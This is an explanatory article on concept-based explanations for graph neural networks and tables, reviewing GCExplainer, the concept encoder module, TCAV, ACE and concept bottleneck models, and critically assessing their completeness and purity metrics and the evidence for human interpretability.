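# Mateja Jamnik's work on concept-based explanations for graph neural networks and tabular data

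## What concept-based explanations are and why graphs and tables are harder than images

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's decision in terms people can recognise. A neural network learns from examples to turn an input into a prediction, using layers of numbers that mean little to people. "This photo was classified as a zebra because of the stripes" is a concept-based explanation. The concept is "striped", a higher-level unit of information than raw pixels. Most research of this kind has dealt with images. Mateja Jamnik and her co-authors extended it to tables and to graphs, which record things and the links between them. In both cases, nobody had listed the concepts in advance.

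Jamnik is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. According to her research page, she combines reasoning with machine learning to get predictions people can understand, with applications in cancer medicine and tutoring. Lucie Charlotte Magister, Dmitry Kazhdan, Vikash Singh and Pietro Liò, also at Cambridge, wrote *GCExplainer* (2021), which extracts concepts from a graph network after training. Jamnik was not a co-author. She did co-write *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) with Magister, Pietro Barbiero and five others. It builds on GCExplainer and makes the concepts part of the network. She is also the last author of *TabCBM* (2023), on tables, with Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, Zohreh Shams, Michael Edward Nelson and Been Kim. Kim, a researcher at Google, had earlier co-written three of the papers on images that this work is modelled on.

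### Pixel scores and concepts

A common way to explain an image classifier is to give each input feature, in this case each pixel, an importance score that measures how strongly the prediction depends on it. The scores form a saliency map, a second picture in which the most important pixels are the brightest. For a photo of a zebra, the map might light up along the animal's flank. But this doesn't show whether the stripes or the outline of the body mattered, and it covers only one photo.

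In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) presented TCAV, a method that can measure how sensitive a network's "zebra" score is to stripes. TCAV runs a set of photos of striped things and a set of random photos through a trained network and records the activations, the numbers that one layer computes for each photo. A linear classifier then separates the two sets, and the vector *v* perpendicular to its boundary represents "striped" in that layer. If *a* is the list of activations for a zebra photo and *h*(*a*) is the network's score for "zebra", the sensitivity of that score to stripes is the directional derivative ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*. A positive value means that a small change in the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos with a positive value, so it describes the whole class.

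Even a random set of photos yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photos, and kept only concepts whose scores were consistent. "Striped" passed this test and was the most important texture for zebras, while a high score for "dotted" in one layer failed it. *FastCAV* (2025), a faster way of computing the same directions, also found that "striped" influenced the zebra class.

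The same team tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, then tested the networks on images without captions to see whether each had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. TCAV scores closely matched the known answer. The workers rated only saliency maps, so the study is good evidence against the maps but weaker evidence that people would do better with concepts.

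### Concept bottleneck models

TCAV gives a post-hoc explanation of a trained network without changing it. The alternative is a model that is explainable by design because it makes its predictions through concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) sets out the standard form, which consists of two functions. The function *g* maps an input *x*, such as a knee x-ray, to a short list of concept values *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The function *f* maps that list to the task label *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*), here a grade for arthritis severity. Since *f* receives only the list, anything the model uses from the x-ray has to pass through the concepts.

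A person can therefore correct the concept values that *g* passes to *f*. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a photo of a living room in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models. Suppose *g* returns 0.6 for brightness, 0.8 for "indoor" and 0.8 for "bed", and *f* predicts "bedroom", although the photo contains no bed. The user sets the value for "bed" to 0.0, and *f* runs again on the corrected list and predicts "living room". This correction, called a concept intervention, requires no retraining.

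Koh and colleagues measured the effect of correcting concepts in a model that grades knee x-rays. They simulated the corrections by copying in values that radiologists had already recorded, without having doctors use the model. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale from 0 to 3.

How much an intervention helps depends on how the model learned its concepts. In joint training, the two functions learn together by minimising

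*L*(*ŷ*, *y*) + λ · Σⱼ *L*(*ĉ*ⱼ, *c*ⱼ).

The first term is the error on the task label *y*. The second, weighted by λ, is the sum of the errors on the concept labels *c*ⱼ, which are human annotations of whether (or how strongly) each concept is present. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the model's concepts no longer matched the radiologists' well, and replacing them with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. A method that works without concept labels has no second term, so its training doesn't enforce a match with human concepts, and any match has to be checked afterwards.

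The bottleneck models lose little accuracy in these tests. The joint model's error on x-rays was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On a task with 200 bird species, it got 19.9% of photos wrong, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Concepts can also be read out of an ordinary network after training with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts each concept from the network's activations. The probe got about 9% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

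Post-hoc methods let someone with a working model keep it. But the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lectures warn that the explanation may misdescribe the model, which adds a second source of error. Post-hoc methods also offer no clean way to intervene, because finding a direction that predicts "bone spur" well does not provide a way to change only the bone spur.

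### What labels cost, and how ACE avoids them

Training a bottleneck model can take a lot of labelling. The bird data contain 11,788 photos with 112 yes-or-no attributes each, or over 1.3 million values. These values were noisy, so Koh and colleagues smoothed them by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, for example, every crow counts as black-winged. Labelling the x-rays required radiologists.

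Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues call such labelling "time consuming and labor intensive" in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). In their alternative, a language model proposes the concepts, and a second model, trained to match pictures with text, scores each photo on each concept. Knab and colleagues point out that this may only replace the need for labels with the need for a suitable pretrained model. They also note that experts often cannot list all the concepts in advance.

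Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, did without a list of concepts. Their method, ACE, takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, 50 in their experiments, and works in three steps:

1. It cuts every image into segments at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 pieces), to catch textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. It resizes each segment, runs it through the network and clusters the segments by the distance between their activations, dropping those that fit no cluster well. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
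3. It computes a TCAV score for each cluster, to find which ones matter for the class.

This is unsupervised concept discovery, meaning that it uses no concept labels. The classifier has still learned from task labels, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes many later methods in which the model learns its concepts from the training signal for the task.

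ACE can find concepts that nobody would have thought to ask about. For basketball photos, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The team inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

Ghorbani and colleagues listed three properties a concept should have rather than defining it precisely. A concept should mean something on its own, and mean much the same to different people. Its examples should resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts. It should also matter for the prediction. They tested the first two properties on 30 people. When participants had to find the odd one out among six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they had to describe a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19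 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". So even with photographs, people agreed far more readily that the pieces belonged together than on what to call them.

### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a discussion thread the nodes are users and the edges are their interactions. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node, the node embedding, by repeatedly combining information from the node's neighbours. The procedure is called message passing. For a node *i* with features *x*ᵢ, one round is

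*h*ᵢ = Σₖ φ(*m*ᵢₖ, *x*ᵢ), with *m*ᵢₖ = msg(*x*ᵢ, *x*ₖ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours *k* of node *i*. Each neighbour contributes a message, φ combines that message with the node's own features, and the results add up to the embedding *h*ᵢ.

In a graph of four nodes, A, B and C all link to one another, and D links only to C. Every node starts with the single feature 1. Each message is the neighbour's number, and φ adds the node's own number to it. Node A has two neighbours, so its new value is (1 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 4. A second round repeats the sum with the new values.

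| Node | Neighbours | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| B | A, C | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| C | A, B, D | 1 | 6 | 28 |
| D | C | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The nodes began identical, so all the differences come from the pattern of links. Information travels one link further with every round. D's value of 8 depends on C having three neighbours. Without the edge between A and C, D would have ended on 6. In a real GNN, the values are vectors and the network learns the functions during training. A final function predicts a label from each embedding. Magister and colleagues suggest in *GCExplainer* that GNNs may be harder to interpret than other networks because they combine a node's features with its position in the graph.

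The toy graph shows why concepts are hard to name. A and B have equal embeddings, so a clustering method would group them, and a person looking at the drawing would probably call the group "corner of a triangle". But after one round the middle node of a plain chain of three also has the value 4, so the network has only computed "has two neighbours". A second round separates the two cases, giving 12 for the middle of the chain and 18 for A and B. But any node whose two neighbours have two and three links gets 18, whether or not those neighbours link to each other, so 18 does not mean "triangle" either.

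### Tables

In tabular data, each row is an example and each column is a feature. A row might be a patient, with columns for age, blood pressure, blood sugar and smoking. Unlike a pixel, a single feature usually already has a name, but combinations of features are harder to identify as concepts. A doctor may well recognise high blood pressure together with high blood sugar in an older patient as one concept, but nothing in the table marks it as such.

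ACE starts by cutting an image into patches, which are sensible candidates for concepts because neighbouring pixels belong together. Tables have no equivalent step because the order of their columns is usually arbitrary. Any subset of columns could underlie a concept, and 20 columns have more than a million subsets, each of which allows any number of formulas. *Table2Image* (2024) gives the example of a cat, which is immediately recognisable in a picture, whereas telling it from a dog by columns such as size means reasoning over several variables at once.

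Perhaps for this reason, more than 80% of the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed use only images. Zarlenga and colleagues present TabCBM as the first work to define what a high-level concept in a table could be. Two years later, the University of Cambridge lectures still list tables among the domains where concepts are "ill-defined".

### Finding first, naming afterwards

Without concept labels, a method has to find a pattern before anyone can decide what it means. ACE's clusters had a fair chance of looking coherent because earlier research had found that distance between activations in large image networks matches people's sense of which pictures look alike. Its output was also a handful of image patches, which most people can name, even if they do not all choose the same word. GCExplainer applies the clustering idea to graphs and cites the same research, but a match with human vision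 in image networks is weak evidence that a GNN groups nodes as a person would. A cluster of nodes or a combination of columns also has no name as obvious as "wheel" is for a patch of tyre.

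## Concepts as clusters in a trained graph network

GCExplainer adapts ACE to graphs by clustering the node embeddings of a trained GNN and treating each cluster as a concept. A person then interprets each cluster by looking at drawings of its nodes.

### From embeddings to pictures

The method is easiest to follow on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph of 700 nodes that Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*. A random base graph, in which a few nodes have very many links, contains 300 of the nodes. The other 400 form 80 "houses", each a square of four nodes with a fifth on top as the roof. The house is the motif, the planted shape that a good explanation should recover. An edge called the "arm" joins each house to the base graph, and 70 random edges add noise. The GNN classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the base graph.

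Magister and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. They train the GNN on the task labels. For BA-Shapes it has three message-passing layers, each of which gives every node 20 numbers.
2. They run the whole graph through the trained network and record each node's embedding in the last of these layers.
3. They choose a number *k* and run k-means, an algorithm that divides the embeddings into *k* clusters. It tries to minimise Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − μⱼ‖², where *h*ᵢ is the embedding of a node in cluster *j* and μⱼ is the centre of that cluster.
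4. For each cluster, they take the five nodes nearest the centre and draw each one with all its neighbours up to *n* links away (its *n*-hop neighbourhood).
5. They look at the five drawings and decide what the nodes have in common.

The user chooses *k* and *n* and interprets the drawings. Different kinds of node share a cluster if *k* is too low, and several clusters show the same thing if it is too high. On BA-Shapes, drawings with *n* = 1 cut off part of the house, while *n* = 3 includes so much of the base graph that the house is hard to see. The team settled on *k* = 10 and *n* = 2. One cluster contained bottom nodes of houses. Two others differed in whether the arm was on the near or the far side of the house, a distinction absent from the task labels.

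To explain a single prediction, the user looks up the node's cluster. For a task about whole graphs, such as predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, the user assigns every node to its cluster and counts the nodes in each one. In one molecule of 53 atoms, 33 belonged to the same concept, which the team interpreted as a row of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached.

### How GNNExplainer differs

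GNNExplainer explains one prediction at a time. It starts from the part of the graph that can influence a node through message passing. Within that part, Ying and colleagues look for the small subgraph *G*ₛ, with node features *X*ₛ, that maximises the mutual information

MI(*Y*, (*G*ₛ, *X*ₛ)) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *G* = *G*ₛ, *X* = *X*ₛ).

Here *Y* is the predicted label and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about *Y* when the network receives only that subgraph. Because there are too many subgraphs to try them all, GNNExplainer gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and drops the edges with low weights. It has to repeat this process for every new prediction.

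Ying and colleagues also proposed explaining a whole class by aligning the subgraphs for ten of its nodes and merging them into a prototype. But finding the largest structure that several graphs share is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large graphs. GCExplainer compares embeddings instead, so it doesn't need to align subgraphs.

Magister and colleagues compared GCExplainer with GNNExplainer on node 514 of BA-Shapes, the top of a house. GNNExplainer highlighted the middle nodes and part of the base graph, whereas GCExplainer's drawings showed complete houses with their arms. On a dataset with planted cycles, GNNExplainer marked only half of a cycle. They found their own explanations more intuitive.

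GCExplainer's concepts are easier to recognise than GNNExplainer's explanations, but partly because of how they are drawn. GNNExplainer selects links for their effect on the prediction, while GCExplainer draws everything within *n* links of a node. No two nodes of a house are more than two links apart, so with *n* = 2 the drawing of any house node contains the whole house, whichever part of it the network relied on. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, list this style of drawing as a minor limitation of their later model, which still uses it for single nodes.

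GNNExplainer may also be a weak method to compare against. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested eight explainers of single predictions on several datasets, including BA-Shapes. They removed edges in each explainer's ranked order and measured how often this lowered the network's output faster than removing edges at random. For node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.54 and a simple gradient method scored 0.86, against a random baseline of 0.5. The measure counts ties as failures, which can lower scores. GNNExplainer did much better at ranking node features (0.90), but BA-Shapes has no informative features.

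### Completeness and purity

Magister and colleagues evaluated the concepts with two scores. Concept completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree, a simple classifier that works through a series of questions, when it predicts a node's task label from its concept. The tree's only input is the node's cluster, so it can do no better than predict the most common label in each cluster. If a cluster contains 30 middle nodes and 10 base nodes, the tree predicts "middle" for all 40 and gets 10 wrong. On BA-Shapes, predicting "base graph" for every node would give an accuracy of 0.43. Completeness was 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen.

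Concept purity measures how alike the drawings for one cluster are. It uses the graph edit distance

GED(*g*₁, *g*₂) = min Σᵢ *c*(*e*ᵢ),

the lowest total cost of a series of edits *e*ᵢ that turns graph *g*₁ into graph *g*₂. Suppose that adding or removing a node or an edge costs 1. Turning a plain house into a house with an arm takes one new node and one new edge, so the distance is 2. If a cluster's drawings are two plain houses and one house with an arm, the three pairs have distances of 0, 2 and 2, and the average is about 1.3. A score of 0 means that all the drawings are identical.

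The team tested GCExplainer on five artificial datasets, in which the GNN classifies nodes, and two real ones, in which it classifies whole graphs. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features, so the GNN must also identify which of the two graphs a node belongs to. The other artificial datasets attach grids or cycles to a random graph or a binary tree. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, and Reddit-Binary contains 2,000 discussion threads, each of which is either a question-and-answer session or a general discussion. The real datasets have no planted motifs, so for them the table lists structures that Ying and colleagues had suggested.

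| Dataset | Structure to find | Model accuracy | Completeness | Average purity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | House | 0.956 | 0.964 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | House, in two communities | 0.990 | 0.678 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 3-by-3 grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | Six-node cycle | 0.955 | 0.949 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 3-by-3 grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | Carbon ring, NO₂ group | 0.869 | 0.713 | 6.968 |
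| Reddit-Binary | Star-like patterns of replies | 0.899 | 0.967 | 5.400 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives an average completeness of 0.753, but the seven scores in the table average about 0.89. An appendix also swaps the model accuracies for BA-Community and BA-Grid. With either accuracy, completeness on BA-Community is far below the model's accuracy. The team attributes this gap to the two base graphs, which have 600 nodes between them, taking up many of the clusters, while the house nodes are split among six of the eight classes. One BA-Community cluster mixed top nodes with bottom nodes.

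The purity scores cover only part of each cluster. Edit distance is slow to compute, so the team compared only the three drawings nearest each centre and left out any with more than 15 nodes. This may explain why, on BA-Shapes drawn with *n* = 3, fifteen clusters scored a perfect 0.000 while ten scored 5.5 and five scored 6.0. *Subgraph Concept Networks* drops purity because its larger concepts make the edit distance infeasible to compute.

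### Whether the clusters mean anything to people

Magister and colleagues conclude that their concepts are "semantically meaningful". Ghorbani and colleagues had tested ACE's clusters on people, but the GCExplainer paper and its appendices report no study with participants. The conclusion therefore depends on the two scores, the team's own reading of the drawings, and the assumption, borrowed from work on image networks, that distances between activations resemble human judgements of similarity.

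One could test that premise for graphs by asking people which neighbourhoods look alike and comparing their answers with distances between embeddings. The paper instead shows that nodes with the same role often lie close together. But the BA-Shapes network learned from labels such as "top of a house", so its training already favoured separating those roles. Even so, a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings showed ten distinct clusters, four of which mixed classes.

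The clusters sometimes go beyond the labels. In Tree-Grid, the labels mark only whether a node belongs to a grid, yet the clusters separated corner nodes from the middle one. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can discover something. But this separation doesn't require human-like similarity, because nodes with the same surroundings get the same embedding anyway, as A and B do in the four-node example.

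The team also listed eight concepts it expected to find in BA-Shapes, such as "bottom node with the arm on the far side". K-means on the unreduced embeddings found at most five, depending on the layer. Two other clustering algorithms found none, because they grouped the nodes of one house instead of nodes with the same role in different houses.

High purity doesn't guarantee a recognisable concept either. On Reddit-Binary with 20 clusters, average purity was 2.056 for drawings with *n* = 1 and 9.000 for *n* = 2, where lower scores mean higher purity. But the team found that the smaller drawings showed too little to be informative, and that only the larger ones made clear which users were experts answering questions and which were reacting to a topic. A cluster can be pure just because its drawings are too simple to differ much. The definition of purity also doesn't account for which node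 a drawing is centred on. The two-hop neighbourhoods of a top node and a bottom node can both be the same house, at distance 0, even though the nodes play different roles.

Completeness has a different weakness. The decision tree learns from the true labels rather than the GNN's predictions, so the score measures how well the clusters predict the true labels. The team nevertheless treats a score close to the model's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent the GNN's reasoning well. *Subgraph Concept Networks* cites GCExplainer when it describes model accuracy as the upper bound for completeness, but GCExplainer's completeness scores exceed model accuracy on four of the seven datasets. The largest gap is on Reddit-Binary, where completeness is 0.967 and model accuracy is 0.899. These two figures are also hard to compare because the tree predicts a thread's label from the concept of a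 single node.

In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) acknowledge that one node's concept cannot represent a whole graph well, so they instead give the tree a count of how often each concept occurs in the graph. Even so, on Reddit-Binary, one of their comparison networks classified 48.05% of threads correctly, about the same as guessing, while its concepts had a completeness of 68.95%. The concepts contained information about the answer that the network failed to use, so high completeness cannot show that a network reasons with its concepts.

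A high completeness score also does not show that people can interpret the concepts. In the appendices to GCExplainer, hierarchical clustering, which merges small clusters into larger ones, reached a completeness of 1.000 on BA-Grid. The team rejected the result because the drawings looked impure and were harder to interpret than those from k-means.

The drawings are least clear on the real datasets, which come closest to how someone would use the method. In the molecules, rings appeared in several concepts and in both classes, so the team could not assign them clearly to one concept. The NO₂ group showed up in only one of the drawings for one concept. On Reddit-Binary, the concept for a question that an expert had answered looked very similar to the one for a user reacting to a topic. The team told them apart by the class labels printed above the drawings, and someone without those labels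 might not have seen two concepts.

### The person in the loop

Magister and colleagues write that completeness and purity scores can guide the user but are "insufficient to pick a suitable k and n", and that the user has to judge whether the drawings are useful and what they mean. On this view, the clusters are candidate concepts that a person who knows the subject interprets or discards.

This is a reasonable way to explore a model, and it answers the objection that no formula can measure meaning. It also makes the method depend on the user's judgement, and the only users in the experiments were the researchers themselves. They knew that BA-Shapes contained houses, chose *n* so that a whole house would fit in the drawing, and left out clusters from the base graph as noise. A chemist or a fraud investigator would often have no known motif to guide these choices. *A Comprehensive Survey on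 the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* similarly calls models that learn concepts without labels "low-trust", because nobody controls what they learn and users have to interpret it themselves.

Finding the planted motif is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nerini and colleagues argue that a network may learn patterns other than those people had in mind, and that an explanation should match the network's behaviour. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that a known correct explanation rarely exists outside artificial data, so it is much easier to check whether an explanation looks plausible than whether it is faithful to the model. According to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025), some explainers that do well on artificial graphs are brittle on real data.

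Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GnnXemplar*, measure faithfulness more directly. Their method also starts from groups of nodes in the embedding space, but a language model writes a rule for each group and revises it where its predictions differ from the GNN's. Fidelity is the share of test nodes for which the rules and the GNN give the same answer. On BA-Shapes it was 0.93, compared with 0.30 to 0.50 for three methods based on recurring subgraphs. GCExplainer was not among them, and the three were designed for classifying whole graphs, so the comparison gives little evidence of how GCExplainer would have done. The result does suggest that groups of embeddings can be used to describe a GNN's behaviour accurately. One rule for BA-Shapes was that nodes outside the houses have at least six neighbours also outside them, which a reader could easily miss in a drawing.

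Armgaan and colleagues also asked 60 people to compare written explanations with drawings of subgraphs. Each participant saw five pairs, with the same explanation in both forms. Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, including 80 of the 120 on BA-Shapes. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a drawing the researchers had chosen because it was small and simple, and that difference was not statistically significant. GCExplainer's clearest drawings are also small and simple, so people might not mind them. But participants only said which form they preferred, and the researchers did not test whether either form helped them understand what the network had learned.

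## Concepts as a layer inside the graph network

GCExplainer leaves the network it explains as opaque as before. In *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, posted in July 2022, Jamnik and her co-authors make this criticism of post-hoc methods for graphs in general. They propose the concept encoder module, a layer between the message-passing layers and the final classifier. It sorts nodes into concepts while the network trains, and the classifier predicts from those concepts. The network is therefore explainable by design, like a concept bottleneck model, but it learns only from task labels.

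The same team published the work at a conference the following year under a new title, *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023). This paper and a shorter workshop version, *Human Interventions in Concept Graph Networks*, call the layer the Concept Distillation Module. "Distillation" here means extracting concepts from the node embeddings, as the "encoder" of 2022 already did. It does not involve a second network, unlike the usual machine learning sense of training a small network to imitate a large one.

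### From an embedding to a code

The module turns each node's embedding *h*ᵢ, a list of *m* numbers, into a code of *m* zeros and ones. It first applies the softmax function, which makes all the numbers positive and scales them to add up to 1:

softmax(*h*ᵢ)ⱼ = exp(*h*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*h*ᵢₖ).

It then divides each value by the largest value that any node *u* has in the same position:

*q*ᵢ = softmax(*h*ᵢ) / maxᵤ softmax(*h*ᵤ).

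Finally, values of at least 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0. Nodes with the same code share a concept. The first two nodes below are from the paper, and the third is added to show what the division does.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | [−1.2, 2.3] | [2.2, 1.8] | [1.02, 1.00] |
| After softmax | [0.03, 0.97] | [0.60, 0.40] | [0.505, 0.495] |
| After division | [0.05, 1.00] | [1.00, 0.41] | [0.84, 0.51] |
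| Code | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | [1, 1] |

Nodes 1 and 2 would have had the same codes without the division, but node 3 would have had [1, 0]. Softmax values add up to 1, so at most one of them can be above 0.5. Softmax alone would therefore allow only *m* + 1 concepts, one for each position and one for a code of all zeros. The paper's count of 2^*m* possible concepts depends on the division.

Even then, 2^*m* is only an upper limit. With two positions, the code [0, 0] can never occur, because one of the two softmax values is always at least 0.5 and dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't lower it. If every position has a value close to 1 in some node, the division changes almost nothing, so codes rarely contain more than a single 1. For BA-Shapes, where *m* is 10, the limit could be from about 11 to 1,024 concepts, depending on how sharply the network separates the nodes.

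The division also makes a node's concept depend on the other nodes. If a fourth node has softmax values of 0.005 and 0.995, node 3's second value drops to just under 0.5 and its code becomes [1, 0], although its embedding has not changed.

According to the 2022 paper, one advantage of the module over k-means is that it finds the number of clusters itself, and *m* only sets the maximum. But the team still had to tune *m*. On Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, it tried several values to get fewer clusters, because the module had been producing many very small ones.

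### From codes to rules

The classifier after the module is a Logic Explained Network, a type of network that Barbiero and Gabriele Ciravegna, another of the co-authors, had helped develop. It takes concepts as its input and learns to rely on only a few of them for each class. After training, one can list the combinations of concepts that lead to a class and join them with "or". One of the rules for BA-Shapes is:

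middle of a house ← (middle node with the arm on the near side) OR (middle node with the arm on the far side).

GCExplainer already separated these two kinds of middle node, but users had to work out how they related to the prediction. The rule makes that relation explicit. As in GCExplainer, people still name the concepts by looking at drawings of the nodes, and the network itself has only codes. If nobody can interpret the drawings for a concept, a rule containing it is no easier to understand.

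On the synthetic datasets, the rules classified at least 90% of nodes correctly and had fewer than three terms on average. They did slightly worse on the two real datasets, which the team attributes to harder tasks and the lack of clear motifs. Outside the team, Ragno (2025) presented another graph model that derives logic rules for its own decisions, in the talk *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*.

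### Accuracy, completeness and purity

The team compared the concept network with a plain GNN that had the same message-passing layers and an ordinary linear classifier. They trained each model five times with different random seeds on the seven datasets used for GCExplainer. Accuracy was comparable overall, but the concept network was about 8% more accurate on Tree-Cycles. Some of that gain may come from the team choosing layer sizes and learning rates that suited the concept network and using the same ones for the plain GNN. The experiments are better evidence that the module does little harm to accuracy than that it improves it.

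The module's completeness was up to about 12% higher than GCExplainer's, but the setup of this comparison also favoured the module. GCExplainer used the 10 or 30 clusters its paper recommended for each dataset, while the module could form more, and more clusters usually make labels easier to predict. The decision tree also received a whole code for the module's concepts but only a cluster number for GCExplainer's.

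The 2022 paper reports purity only for the best concept in each dataset, whereas the GCExplainer paper averaged over concepts. The module scored close to the ideal of zero on the synthetic data, matching or beating GCExplainer. It scored slightly worse than GCExplainer on Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. A near-zero score therefore means that at least one concept had nearly identical drawings, but it provides little information about the other concepts.

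According to the 2023 abstract, completeness was 4.8% higher and purity scores were 36.5% lower on average, both of which are improvements. The 4.8% average is consistent with the earlier 12%, which was the largest gain. The 36.5% is harder to judge because relative changes look large when scores are near zero. A drop from 0.2 to 0.1 is a 50% improvement, but a person comparing the drawings would hardly notice it.

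The team also tried the module with three other kinds of message passing on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. In five of the six cases, accuracy was at least comparable to the matching plain GNN's. Completeness was also higher than GCExplainer's in all but one case. Purity improved on BA-Shapes but was slightly worse on BA-Community.

### Correcting concepts that nobody has labelled

Because the classifier works from concepts, a person can intervene on them, for example by moving a middle node of a house out of a base-graph concept. In the 2022 experiments, such interventions raised accuracy to over 98% on the synthetic datasets, including 100% on BA-Shapes and BA-Grid, though accuracy rose much more gradually on BA-Community. On the two real datasets, fewer than ten interventions raised accuracy by up to about 10%.

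These gains are difficult to interpret because the graph datasets, unlike the x-rays that Koh and colleagues used, have no recorded concepts. Someone has to decide which concept is correct, and a person who knows the right task label could pick a concept that leads to it. Accuracy would then rise even if the concept were meaningless.

The gain on real data is also too large to come from correcting ten molecules one by one. Even if the test set held only a tenth of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, that would raise accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. Each intervention probably changed the predictions for many molecules at once. That would be useful in practice, but a single mistaken correction could also spoil many predictions.

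Both versions of the paper say that interventions can increase human trust, but none of the five metrics in the 2022 version measures trust or involves participants. The 2022 abstract says that interventions "significantly improve" performance, which was changed to "improve" in the 2023 abstract.

### Fine-grained and rare concepts

In BA-Community, the module separated planted houses of the same shape by which of the two communities they belonged to, so its concepts reflected node features as well as links. In BA-Grid, it grouped nodes on opposite sides of a grid, which makes sense because their surroundings are mirror images.

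The module also picked out rare cases. In BA-Shapes, one of the random edges joined the top of a house to the base graph, and the module gave that node its own concept. GCExplainer's ten clusters did not reveal this case. The team found similar cases in BA-Community and Tree-Cycles, but none in BA-Grid or Tree-Grid.

This could help someone check a dataset for oddities. But because the cluster contained only one node, nobody can check what its members have in common or easily tell a rare concept from a node that the network failed to place. The researchers could recognise the unusual house because they knew that BA-Shapes contains random edges.

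The team had no such knowledge of the real data. One concept in Mutagenicity had a single example, and one in Reddit-Binary had three. The team writes that, without expert knowledge, it could not confirm whether these rare motifs match human expectations. A chemist might have recognised the Mutagenicity motif as an unusual chemical group or dismissed it as noise.

The large number of clusters also makes it harder to get an overview of the model. The researchers accept this, but point out that the rules show which concepts matter for each class. They consider the restriction to one concept per node a more serious limitation. For example, an atom in a ring and next to a nitrogen atom can't belong to both "ring" and "next to nitrogen". The network needs a third concept for the combination, and the user has to notice how it relates to the other two.

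### From node concepts to whole graphs

To classify a whole molecule or discussion thread, the network has to combine the nodes of its graph into one description. The module does this by pooling, or averaging over all the nodes. Dominici, Magister and colleagues (2023) found a flaw in this step while building *SHARCS*, a model that combines graphs with images or tables. Two graphs with different sets of node concepts can end up with the same graph concept, so a graph may get the wrong one.

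For example, if all three nodes of one graph have the code [1, 0], while in another graph two nodes have [1, 0] and the third has [0, 1], the averages are [1, 0] and [0.67, 0.33]. A threshold of 0.5 turns both averages into [1, 0], so the second graph's code no longer reflects its third node. If that node belonged to the NO₂ group of a molecule, the graph concept would leave out a part that a chemist might look for.

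Dominici and colleagues changed the calculation in three ways:

1. They assign node concepts with a Gumbel softmax, a randomised version of softmax that pushes each node towards a single concept.
2. They add up the node concepts instead of averaging them, so the result reflects how often each one occurs. The two graphs above become [3, 0] and [2, 1].
3. They rescale each count relative to the other graphs in the same batch and apply a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

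If the batch contains only these two graphs, the average counts are [2.5, 0.5]. The first graph is above average only in the first position and the second graph only in the second, so their codes are [1, 0] and [0, 1]. Graphs with different counts still share a code whenever they are above average in the same positions. The experiments in *SHARCS* compare complete models for mixed data, so they don't show how much this change helps by itself.

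*Subgraph Concept Networks*, from 2026, addresses another effect of averaging, which is that a few informative nodes have little influence on the average of a large graph. Magister and colleagues report that the concepts visible among the nodes disappear after pooling. Their network first softly assigns each node to one of several subgraphs. For each subgraph, it then runs further message passing, pools the nodes and computes a score between 0 and 1. The final prediction uses only these scores.

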